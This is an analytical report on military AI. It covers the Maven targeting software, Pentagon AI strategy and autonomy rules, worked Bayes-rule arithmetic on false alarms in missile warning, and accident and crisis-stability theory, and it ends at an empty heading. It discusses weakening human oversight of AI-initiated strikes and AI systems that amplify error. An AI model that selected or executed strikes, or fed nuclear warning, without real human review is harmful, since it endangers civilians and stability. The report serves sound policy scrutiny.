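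The demonstration showed how quickly a target can move through the software, but not how anyone checks that the target is correct. A former senior defence official dismissed the demonstration to DefenseScoop as an "extended Palantir commercial" and complained that viewers had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war. A former official, also speaking anonymously, said that the platform could "in theory" change from a system that proposes targets for people to review into one that military forces use to carry out the targeting itself.

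Officials say that Maven cuts the time from sensor to weapon from hours to minutes or less. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has tested the platform in exercises since 2020. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people in the corps could match the output of the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Maven doesn't explain the whole difference, since twenty years of better computers and networks would have reduced the staff needed anyway. The comparison also measures how many targets the staff could handle, so a small staff could match the old output while making more mistakes.

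Figures from the war with Iran have the same weakness. Stanley said in a sworn declaration that American forces used AI to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours, and he later credited Maven with helping them hit 13,000 in 38 days. Many of the first targets were presumably fixed sites that planners had listed before the war. The pace also depended on how many aircraft and bombs were available, so the totals can't show how much time the software saved.

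### Speed and the fear of rivals

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, adopted an AI strategy whose main theme is speed. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calls military AI a race and writes that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. One of his seven priority projects would develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". He also wants new commercial models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release.

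Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must remove, and a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. The strategy measures progress by how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Hegseth does not mention precision or civilian harm anywhere in it. He may take both for granted, but officials who report each month on speed and usage have little reason to spend time on error rates.

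China's government had expressed a similar fear in its 2019 defence white paper, which warned of a growing technological gap and admitted that the Chinese military lagged far behind the world's leading forces. The paper also predicted the arrival of "intelligent" warfare. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Neither statement is about target recognition, so they are evidence of rivalry more than of interest in any particular system.

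American officials often add that their rivals have fewer scruples. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, accuses unnamed competitors of using AI with little regard for human oversight. Ross Coffman, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran want weapons that detect movement and fire automatically. Neither offers evidence. The claim is plausible for some weapons, possibly including the V2U, but it also helps anyone arguing for fewer restrictions at home.

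### Nuclear targets

Nuclear planners want to find mobile missile launchers for the same reason conventional forces do, though success could make an enemy fear a first strike. Reuters reported in 2018 that the Pentagon was secretly funding AI to find mobile nuclear missiles, and that one programme's proposed budget had more than tripled to $83 million. Reuters relied on budget documents and officials, most of whom spoke anonymously. Whether the software worked is not public.

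Published research deals with easier targets. In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri described a system that searched 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for air-defence missile sites in 42 minutes, compared with about 60 hours for people working without it. Those sites have distinctive layouts and do not move. Satellite images do not show a launcher hidden in a tunnel or under trees, so faster software would not help to find it.

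Submarines are even harder to find, because light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater. Navies mainly listen for them, and AI could help pick out a faint engine from the noise of waves, whales and merchant ships. Australia, Britain and the United States announced in December 2023 that they would use shared algorithms on patrol aircraft to process data from sonobuoys, which are floating microphones. These aircraft hunt all kinds of submarines, and it is an inference that the algorithms can follow one carrying nuclear missiles. The inference is doubtful unless the crews already know roughly where to drop the buoys.

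The best-documented interest in using AI for nuclear targeting is in revising war plans faster. During the Cold War, the United States needed more than a year to prepare a new version of its main nuclear war plan. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review now lists "adaptive nuclear planning" as an essential function of nuclear command. In 2025, the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI would support data processing and decisions while people made the final decisions. The nuclear targeting tool that Saltini and colleagues outline goes well beyond what these official sources describe.

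### Rules against mistakes

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and pass realistic tests. Most autonomous weapons that could kill people also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need.

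Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and in some cases a commander could exercise enough judgment by deciding where and when to release the weapon. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a commander sends drones against a particular tank formation but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected.

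A larger gap concerns software like Maven. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which probably includes a program that proposes targets for a person to approve, even if it influences thousands of strikes. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. The House Armed Services Committee took a similar view in its defence bill for 2027, which would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate committee's version would write the duty to exercise human judgment into law.

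Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that fell in early September. The 2023 text appears to be the latest version the Pentagon has published.

Until the directive covers such software, the main protection is ordinary target review. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page military manual on the subject, according to which careless target development can harm the United States strategically. The US military makes two separate checks. In vetting, intelligence analysts assess whether the information about a target is accurate. In validation, the commander's staff assess whether attacking the target would serve the mission and be lawful, and check it against a list of places that forces must not strike, such as hospitals and schools.

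Vetting is the check most likely to catch a classifier's mistake, but it takes skilled analysts time. If software proposes ten times as many targets and the number of analysts stays the same, they can spend only a tenth as much time on each target unless the software also does some of the checking. The rules for approving strikes may also be changing. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target*, a SoftwareSeni company blog post summarising a Bloomberg report, says the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not release it. It says commanders may in some cases supervise AI-initiated strikes and veto them, instead of approving each one in advance as before. The post is weak evidence of what the doctrine permits, because it is a second-hand summary and the doctrine itself is secret.

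The Pentagon has meanwhile weakened the offices that study mistakes. In 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm, which created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and placed specialists in the commands. Under Hegseth the Pentagon moved in 2025 to close the centre, and it cut the staff of its independent weapons-testing office by about half. Toh and Ayoub warn that these cuts make it harder to ensure that AI systems work as promised. Feinberg, by contrast, expects the new status his order gives Maven to bring "rigorous testing and evaluation standards", though applying them will require testing staff.

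### Precision on paper

Officials use "precision" to mean that a weapon lands where its crew aimed it, that the crew aimed at the right object, or that the strike spared nearby civilians. A guided bomb that lands within a metre of its aim point but hits the wrong house is precise only in the first sense. AI in target identification mostly concerns the second.

Trump's memorandum promises "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" and gives no figures. In a 2019 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Russia argued, also without giving figures, that such weapons could aim more accurately than people and hit fewer civilians by mistake. Makarchuk's hit rates are closer to a measurement, but they are about how often a drone reaches the object its pilot chose, and his 80 per cent was a forecast. The Israeli, Ukrainian and American numbers are counts of targets, detections,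 staff or minutes.

AI could still make strikes more accurate. An analyst who no longer has to watch empty roads could spend the time finding out who lives in a building. To measure the effect, the Pentagon would have to sample targets proposed with and without AI, establish what was at each place, and compare the errors for targets that were similarly hard to identify. CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, a Georgetown study of AI in Army operations, recommends putting teams in the combatant commands to help with data and evaluation, which would be a sensible first step.

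A simpler figure is the share of the software's proposed targets that vetting officers reject. A low rate could mean that the software is good or that the officers are rushing. An outside team could find out which by re-examining some of the approved targets.

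## The arithmetic of false alarms and wrong targets

Governments publish few error rates, but anyone can calculate what a given rate would lead to. The results often surprise people, because even a good detector of a very rare event produces mostly false alarms.

### Bayes' rule for an alarm

Let p be the base rate, here the share of all cases examined that are real attacks. The system raises an alarm in a share d of the attacks and a share f of the harmless cases. Among N cases there are pN attacks, which set off dpN alarms, and (1 − p)N harmless cases, which set off f(1 − p)N more. The chance that an alarm is real is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels out:

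chance of attack, given an alarm = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

By Bayes' rule, even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of attacks, gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless cases, and examines a million cases, of which 100 are attacks. It will raise 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. About 99 in every 100 alarms will be false, although the maker could fairly describe the system as 99 per cent accurate.

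The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, d/f. This ratio is how many times likelier the alarm is in an attack than in a harmless case. In the example, odds of 1 to 9,999 and a likelihood ratio of 99 give odds of 1 to 101. Engineers can improve the likelihood ratio, but they can't change how rare attacks are. A confidence score that rates only the signal doesn't account for that rarity. According to the duty officer's account in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), the Soviet satellite system gave its false alarm of 1983 the "highest" confidence.

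### What an 80 per cent cut would do

The Space Force's figure of 1,200 false alarms for each real event implies a base rate of about 0.08 per cent. If its machine-learning filter removed 80 per cent of false tracks and no real ones, 240 false tracks would remain for each real event, and a track that passed would be real only about 0.4 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio would be five, because every real track would pass and one in five false tracks would. For a track that passed to have an even chance of being real, the filter would have to remove 1,199 of every 1,200 false tracks.

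It could still be worth its budget, which Sodders gives as $5.4 million. At 6,500 tracks a month, a new track appears about every seven minutes. After the cut, one would appear about every half hour, so the crew could spend far longer on each.

The ratio of 1,200 false tracks to each real one was already hard to reconcile with the launches of 2020, and later counts make it look even less likely. The US military tracked more than 11,000 missile launches in the war in Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2023, according to Aviation Week's *Spacecom*, or about 800 a month. If 800 of the 6,500 tracks were real, there would be about seven false tracks for each real one, and after the same 80 per cent cut in false alarms, a surviving track would be real about 41 per cent of the time. *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* (Grim, 2025) quotes a general's count of thousands of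 launches and tens of thousands of infrared events over two years. That also suggests a ratio nearer ten to one, although an infrared event need not be a suspected missile. A surviving track is about a hundred times more likely to be real under the Ukraine count than under the 1,200-to-one ratio, so a percentage cut in false alarms says little about how reliable the remaining warnings are unless the base rate is known.

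A real launch is also very rarely an attack on the United States, and none of those 11,000 was. A missile's course usually makes clear that it isn't attacking the country. The dangerous cases are the few where the course leaves doubt, such as a research rocket rising from near a submarine patrol area.

It is unclear whether the filter entered service. Reim wrote in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that it would start work in 2025, but the Space Force does not appear to have announced that it did. Space Systems Command did not mention the filter when it announced the acceptance of data processing for the FORGE ground system in September 2025.

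SciTec, the company that wrote FORGE's processing software, says it has put machine learning at every level of that software ("AI/ML throughout the stack") and that this makes the system dramatically more sensitive (SciTec, 2025). Northrop Grumman built its filter to remove false tracks, whereas SciTec emphasises finding fainter missiles sooner. These aims conflict. John Stengel, a director at Northrop, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. SciTec does not give a false-alarm rate.

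Stengel also described the filter differently from Sodders, saying that it marks a track as probably false but still shows it to the operator. This would prevent the software from hiding a real launch. But operators would save little time if they checked every marked track carefully, and they could miss a real launch if they learned to ignore marked tracks.

### How strong the evidence must be

The right moment to raise an alarm depends on costs as well as chances. Suppose a false alarm would cost A and a miss would cost M. Someone who wants the lowest expected cost should raise the alarm when the chance of an attack times M is greater than the chance of no attack times A. Combined with the odds form of Bayes' rule, this becomes:

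likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (A / M)

The evidence must be stronger when attacks are rarer or false alarms would do more harm, and it can be weaker when a miss would do more harm. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) traces this weighing of harms to 1950s research on signal detection.

For soldiers at a base under threat, a false alarm means a few minutes in a bunker. If one track in 1,201 is a missile coming towards them, and missing it is 10,000 times as bad as taking cover needlessly, the rule requires a likelihood ratio of only 0.12. They should therefore take cover even when the signal itself points towards a false alarm. The calculation assumes that they take cover every time, but some will stop doing so after many false alarms.

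With nuclear missiles, the decision is whether to launch, and A is the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake. M is smaller than it looks because it excludes the damage from the incoming warheads, which would land whether or not the country fired back. It includes only what a prompt launch would save, chiefly the missiles the enemy would otherwise destroy on the ground and whatever they add to deterrence. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* argues from published data on missile accuracy and silo strength that American missiles would survive a first strike, so a policy of launching early adds no deterrence. If that is right, M is close to zero for the United States, and hardly any warning could justify a launch.

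A state with a few missiles in known places has much more to lose by waiting. With invented values, the likelihood ratio a government would need before launching looks like this:

| A miss, compared with a false alarm | One case in a million is an attack | One case in a thousand is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as bad (missiles safe at sea) | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Equally bad | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
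| Ten times as bad (missiles easy to destroy) | 100,000 | 100 |

By its own values, the government that fears a disarming strike is rational to launch on evidence a hundred times weaker than the government with submarines would need, so it accepts more false alarms. In a crisis, when an attack is more likely, it needs a likelihood ratio of only 100, almost exactly what the "99 per cent accurate" system described earlier provides. It would then launch on a 9 per cent chance of attack.

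The rule leaves out people whose losses the government doesn't count, including those the government would kill by mistake. It also treats M as fixed, although a government that hides its missiles better can wait for better evidence. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) treated the launch policy as the choice to be made. They proposed a way to compute the chance of an accidental strike and the chance of being unable to respond under four American options, ranging from launch on impact to launch on warning.

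Real warning systems have several thresholds, because a telephone call has much less serious consequences than a launch. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how false alarms could lead to war between the United States and Russia. According to its *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), American officers held between 43 and 255 of the lowest-level warning conferences each year from 1977 to 1983, and either zero or two a year at the next level.

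### Two sensors and a shared fault

A second sensor helps because independent false alarms rarely coincide. Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each give one false alarm a year, at a random time, and each alarm lasts ten minutes. For the two to overlap, the radar alarm must start within ten minutes of the satellite alarm, before or after. That is a 20-minute window in a year of 525,600 minutes, so the two would overlap by chance about once in 26,000 years.

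This result no longer holds if the two systems share a fault. If 1 per cent of the alarms come from something that affects both systems, such as a computer that processes both sets of data, a joint false alarm occurs once a century. Improving each sensor separately would barely reduce that rate. Filters that removed 80 per cent of the false alarms arising in each sensor alone would make chance overlaps about 25 times rarer, but the shared fault would still cause a joint alarm once a century.

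The same limit applies to likelihood ratios. The ratios of independent sensors multiply, so two sensors with ratios of 1,000 each give a combined ratio of a million. But if one in a hundred satellite false alarms is accompanied by a radar false alarm, the radar's agreement can multiply the odds by at most 100, however good the radar is. Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, raised the problem in 1987. According to a summary by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018), he thought it very unlikely that redundant sensors would give false reports on the same day, but warned that a system whose sensors share a failure mode "may defeat itself".

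One false alarm a year is an optimistic assumption. Barrett and colleagues estimate that a lowest-level conference lasted between one and six minutes on average, most likely 3.5. If all 255 conferences in the busiest year were false alarms, half caused by satellites and half by radars, a satellite alarm and a radar alarm would have overlapped about once in five years. At 43 conferences a year, they would have overlapped once in 160 years, because the number of overlaps increases with the square of the number of alarms. An overlap would have looked like an attack only if the radar also showed missiles where the satellite data predicted them.

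These calculations treat alarms as a Poisson process, meaning they arrive independently at a steady average rate. Real faults tend to cluster, since a broken part can keep causing alarms until someone finds it. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, counted six American false alarms from 1978 to 1980. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, reports that three more malfunctions set off the warning system within months of the November 1979 alarm.

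A sensor's failure to detect anything is also evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell tested their model on the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts misread at the time. In missile warning, the absence of a signal usually makes an attack less likely. If a radar detects 95 per cent of real attacks and shows nothing when the warheads should be in view, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about twenty. Waiting for the radar can therefore be more useful than any improvement to the satellite's software.

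In a crisis, much of this protection can disappear. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, on how NORAD, the American and Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America, judged warnings. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and agreement between any two was enough for high confidence. When tension was already high, intelligence counted as one of the two, so a single false alarm from satellites or radars could produce high confidence. If satellites and radars each gave one false alarm a year, the chance of at least one during a 30-day crisis would be about 15 per cent. American forces spent 30 days on heightened alert over Cuba in 1962.

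Under Bayes' rule, a crisis should make any alarm more believable. NORAD's formula applied this idea crudely. It went further by treating the unexplained loss of a sensor during a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs or jamming might have caused it. A breakdown that would have been only a nuisance in peacetime could therefore count as evidence of an attack.

### One verdict from combined data

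When one program fuses satellite and radar data into a single verdict, both sensors depend on that program. In their study of Chinese interest in fusion, Richter and Tom acknowledge that it reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps working when one fails. But it can also make weak evidence look strong.

Suppose the odds of an attack are one to a million, and a satellite and a radar each have a likelihood ratio of 1,000, meaning that each is 1,000 times more likely to raise an alarm if there is an attack than if there isn't. If both raise an alarm, a program that assumes they are independent will multiply the ratios and report a 50 per cent chance of attack. But if one satellite false alarm in a hundred coincides with a radar false alarm, the true chance is at most about 9 per cent. If one in ten does, it is at most about 1 per cent. A trained model could learn to correct for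 this, but only from examples in which both sensors gave false alarms together, and there are very few of those.

The program can also make mistakes of its own. If it misreads some unusual combination of data as an attack once a century, officers will get a false alarm that often even if both sensors are perfect. Showing officers each sensor's own report beside the fused score would help them notice such a mistake. But if engineers have trained separate programs for satellites and radars on the same simulated attacks, both may fail on the same events.

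### Failures that have not happened yet

A system can pass every trial in a test and still have a failure rate above zero. If its true failure rate is q, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. That chance is 5 per cent when q is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

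In the Space Force's trial of its filter, n is the number of real launches, because only real launches can show whether the filter loses them. If there were 1,200 false tracks for every real one, the trial's 100,000 tracks would have included about 83 launches, and the filter's loss rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent. At that rate, it would lose about 200 of the 6,000 launches that Whiting reported for 2025. If the ratio were seven to one, n would be about 12,500, and the limit would fall to one or two lost launches a year. These are upper limits, and the filter may lose none.

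The rule also applies only if future launches resemble those in the test. Stengel told C4ISRNET that when countries bring out new weapons, Northrop has to add them to the training data. Until it does, n for a new missile is zero, so the trial provides no evidence of how well the system recognizes it.

For the same reason, a long peace gives only limited reassurance. Barrett and colleagues knew of no highest-level conference in the roughly 37 years that the American procedures had existed. Three divided by 37 is about 8 per cent a year, so that record alone could not rule out an average of one such conference every twelve years.

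Their model also needs the probability that leaders would launch after such a mistaken warning. They count one comparable case in calm times, when Russian leaders did not launch after a Norwegian research rocket set off an alarm in 1995, and none in a crisis. For a crisis, they therefore treat every probability from zero to one as equally likely, which averages 50 per cent. For calm times, the Norwegian case lowers the average to a third. These averages reflect a lack of data and are very weak evidence of how presidents behave. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that figures based on so little evidence may be "fuzzy". They are still useful for comparing two policies under the same assumptions, but much less useful for predicting the number of years before a war.

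Such models also have problems that more data would not solve. Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that the analyst and the leader agree on the costs. They also treat the enemy's intentions as fixed while the crisis develops, so the analyst must restart the model if those intentions change. The second assumption fits a nuclear crisis badly, because one side's alert can prompt the other to consider an attack, though it may be acceptable for a fleet already on its way to Hawaii.

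### From 50 targets a day to 1,000

Targeting produces far more cases than nuclear warning, so even a small error rate can produce many mistakes. If officers nominate 50 targets a day and 5 per cent are wrong, they make 2.5 mistakes a day. If software lets them nominate 1,000 a day and only 2 per cent are wrong, they make 20, eight times as many, even though the error rate has fallen by more than half. To hold mistakes at 2.5 a day, the error rate would have to fall to 0.25 per cent.

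Whether the software has increased the number of mistakes depends on what the force would have done without it. The longer list also contains 980 correct targets, compared with 47 or 48 before. If commanders would have struck 980 real targets anyway, the old method would have produced about 52 mistakes, most of which the software has prevented. If they strike the extra targets only because the software can supply them, it has added 17.5 mistakes a day. Israel's air force could bomb targets faster than officers could find them, which suggests that longer lists meant more strikes in Israel's case.

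Review catches some of the mistakes, but it may catch a smaller share as the list grows. Suppose analysts with enough time catch 80 per cent of the wrong targets on the short list, and rushed analysts catch 50 per cent of those on the long one. The number of mistakes reaching the strike stage each day then rises twentyfold, from 0.5 to 10.

The 2 per cent is also unlikely to stay fixed, because base rates matter in targeting too. Take a classifier that finds 90 per cent of rocket launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other vehicles. Near the front, where one vehicle in ten might be a launcher, about 9 per cent of the vehicles it flags are the wrong ones. In a city where one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher, the same classifier's figure is 92 per cent. A force that has found the obvious targets and widens its search should expect a larger share of the vehicles it flags to be wrong,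 even if a test near the front went well.

By the Pentagon's count, American forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. Each percentage point of error would mean 130 wrong targets, though the true rate is not public. In this calculation, an empty shed and a full school each count as one mistake, and the result is only an average. Human analysts working separately tend to make scattered mistakes, but a model that confuses a certain kind of bus with a launcher can repeat that mistake wherever the bus appears. An average of 20 wrong targets a day could therefore mean almost none for weeks and then hundreds in one town.

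## Theories of accident and of stability in a crisis

An error rate describes how often one part of a warning system fails. Whether a failure leads to disaster depends on how it affects the other parts and how frightened people respond. Sociologists have studied how small faults combine into accidents, and strategists have studied why a government might launch an attack based on doubtful information.

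### Normal accidents and high reliability

In 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A control-room light went out when the system signaled the valve to close, even though the valve stayed open, so the operators thought it was shut. A gauge reading also led them to think there was too much water, so they cut the supply. Part of the reactor core melted. Each fault was minor, but nobody had trained the operators for all of them at once.

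In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents will happen sooner or later in any system that combines complex interaction with tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each event sets off the next with little slack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, by Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, describes slack as the time, visibility and opportunity people need to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff have time to fix a timetabling error before it causes other problems. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough for engineers to foresee most of the ways it can fail. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

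Perrow doubted that good management could solve the problem, because complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of organisation. Complexity produces unexpected events that operators need freedom to investigate, while tight coupling leaves so little time that they need to follow a drilled procedure without argument. A missile-warning crew with four minutes to assess an alarm needs both the freedom and the procedure.

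Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more hopeful. They studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few serious accidents, including air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The researchers credited the organisations' safety record to leaders who put safety first, duplicate checks, constant practice, and a habit of reporting small mistakes. Their account became known as high-reliability theory.

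The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He concluded that Perrow's theory better explained the many dangerous incidents he found in the archives, some of them from the Cuban missile crisis. The case had seemed to favour high-reliability theory, since no American nuclear weapon had ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident. But some safeguards had caused new dangers, because every added device or check is another part that can interact with the rest. Officers who feared blame had also played down mistakes, so the forces learned less from those mistakes than high-reliability theory would predict.

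Sagan also wrote about the "always-never dilemma". A nuclear force must always be ready to launch immediately but must never launch by accident or without authority, and Sagan thought no organisation could fully meet both demands. Anyone who sets the alarm threshold of a missile-warning classifier faces much the same conflict, because a lower threshold misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms.

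Neither theory is easy to refute. La Porte and Rochlin objected that they had never claimed that good organisation makes accidents impossible, so an accident does not disprove their theory. Decades without a disaster do not disprove Perrow's theory either, because it holds that one will come eventually. Analysts also tend to discover how tightly coupled a system was only after it has failed.

The theories disagree less than one might expect about AI in missile warning. High reliability depends on practice, and crews get plenty from ordinary missile launches. If a new program handles those badly, somebody should notice fairly soon. But nobody can practise on a real nuclear attack, so even high-reliability theory gives little reason to trust a program's warning that one has begun.

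### Couplings that AI adds, and couplings it could loosen

Software could do in seconds much of the checking that two American operators now do on each missile track. If commanders then shortened the procedure, they would remove the slack that lets people catch mistakes. The software would loosen the coupling if commanders instead kept the procedure at its current length and gave the crew the time saved.

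Identical software also couples machines that seem separate, so that one flaw can make them all fail together. Horowitz and colleagues recall that in 2007 eight F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the international date line. Eight human navigators would have been very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call a similar danger "algorithmic monoculture". When everyone in a headquarters relies on the same models, the staff lose the differences in thinking that let one person notice what another has missed.

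In nuclear warning, monoculture could make sensors and intelligence less independent of each other. During a Cold War crisis, NORAD's formula counted intelligence as one of the two sources needed for high confidence. Suppose a language model now summarises reports of enemy troop movements and wrongly describes the movements as preparations for war. A false alarm from a satellite an hour later would seem to confirm the summary. If officers also used that model to interpret the satellite alarm, the two sources would agree more often than separate sources should.

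A machine can also reinforce its users' mistakes. In the late Cold War, the KGB ran a computer program called VRYAN, which compared Soviet and American strength to warn leaders when they might need to strike first. Horowitz and colleagues, drawing on a declassified American intelligence review, write that Soviet officers tended to submit data that matched their leaders' fears. The program's results then strengthened those fears. VRYAN did not use machine learning, but a modern model could go wrong in the same way, and faster, if intelligence officers fed it selected reports.

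Some uses of AI would help contain errors or reduce the pressure to act quickly. A program that identifies a failing radar could stop the fault from spreading into the combined assessment. Software that reroutes messages around damaged links would help leaders trust that their orders will get through after an attack, which makes waiting less frightening. The wording on a screen can also affect how much an officer trusts the system. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the display read "missile strike", although the satellites had measured only flashes of light. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a display reading "flash" would have made the officer less likely to defer to the machine, though it would have required an extra step to interpret.

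The option to launch on warning is the tightest coupling in the chain, and governments could give it up without new software. Daryl Kimball recommends moving away from prompt retaliation in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He also wants nuclear-armed states to discuss automated "firebreaks", which would stop command systems from carrying out AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear use. By Sagan's reasoning, a firebreak is another part that can fail, perhaps by blocking a legitimate order, so armed forces are likely to resist it.

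### Would better warning calm a crisis?

Optimists argue that AI could make a crisis more stable, because governments often fear the worst when they know too little. If software can follow an enemy's forces closely, leaders can see that no surprise attack is under way, and an enemy who knows it is being watched has less reason to attempt one. Hruby and Miller judged in 2021 that AI for decision support and reliable communications would probably be stabilising and fairly low in risk. In a 2025 study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American group that works to reduce nuclear danger, Shaw, Williams and colleagues list better confidence in warning among the opportunities that commercial technology offers, and new vulnerabilities for nuclear forces among the risks.

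This argument depends on the software being good at detecting preparations for an attack. If it detects only half of them, finding nothing should at most halve the estimated odds of an attack. Nobody can measure the true detection rate because, as Horowitz and colleagues point out, there are no data on what reliably precedes a nuclear first strike. A country preparing its missiles to attack may also look the same as one preparing them because it expects to be attacked.

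Good performance in peacetime can make this problem worse. Users come to trust a program that has correctly judged thousands of test launches, but a crisis can bring jamming, decoys and unusual troop movements that were not in its training data. If the program also gives no reasons for its verdict, an adviser who suspects a mistake has little evidence to show the president.

At the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, officers from Pakistan, the Netherlands and China warned that AI leaves people too little time to assess a situation rationally, according to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*. Kimball adds that commanders under pressure may receive AI-generated lists of options that leave out the more creative ways to end a crisis.

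Whether AI gives leaders more or less time to decide depends on how governments use the minutes it saves. A president could use an extra minute to call Moscow, while a general might prefer to attack a minute sooner, especially if the enemy is also getting faster. Horowitz and colleagues note that quick automated reactions can help a country when it alone has them, partly by giving its leaders more time, but can harm everyone when both sides have them. Each government might therefore have good reason to buy such systems, yet both could end up with less time than before.

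Two countries' programs could also react to each other, as trading programs did on 6 May 2010, when they helped push American share prices down by about 9 per cent within minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss almost as quickly, and the exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices, but nobody can undo a missile strike. The comparison fits conventional weapons better than nuclear ones, because people still make nuclear decisions. But a conventional war fought at machine speed could make one side fear losing its capital, or its nuclear command posts, before its leaders have understood what is happening. Automated strikes could also hit a headquarters that controls both conventional and nuclear forces.

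These arguments assume that leaders trust the machines too much, but leaders may instead distrust them. Horowitz and colleagues think that governments that see automation as unpredictable might take fewer risks in a crisis. They concluded in 2019 that the net effect on nuclear stability "remains to be seen". Two of the three have since written about the subject again, most recently Scharre, with Depp, in June 2026. Neither the deals on human control nor the wider use of AI since 2019 settles the question.

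### Why finding missiles can make both sides readier to shoot

Trucks and submarines protect nuclear weapons from a first strike only while the enemy cannot find them. Suppose a government expects 60 of its 100 mobile launchers to survive an attack. Its enemy then announces new tracking software, and the government now expects only five to survive, few enough that the enemy's missile defences might intercept their missiles. Because it would have more to lose by waiting, the government would now launch on a weaker warning.

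In a crisis, a government that fears an attack on its missile launchers might scatter them, raise their alert level, or let local commanders fire without asking the capital. The enemy would probably see some of this by satellite, and might conclude that it must attack before the launchers disappear into the forest, which is what the first government feared. The economist Thomas Schelling described this spiral around 1960 as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It can happen even if neither side wants a war, as long as each thinks that the other may be about to start one and that it is better to shoot first.

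The software does not have to work for this to happen. An owner that overrates it may attack and discover that many launchers survived, while a target that overrates it may fire early at an enemy that could not have disarmed it. Shanahan (2025) makes the related point in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the mere perception that a state is bringing AI into nuclear command could be destabilising.

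According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Chinese firm MizarVision says it can follow the transport of American medium-range missiles in Asia "in real time". Another Chinese firm claims that nothing is completely stealthy to AI, though the Daily Herald reports that American officials and former analysts are sceptical. The missiles MizarVision refers to are conventional, and a firm looking for customers has a reason to exaggerate. But a worried general on the other side may still feel obliged to plan as if the claim were true.

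### Why a disarming strike would still be hard

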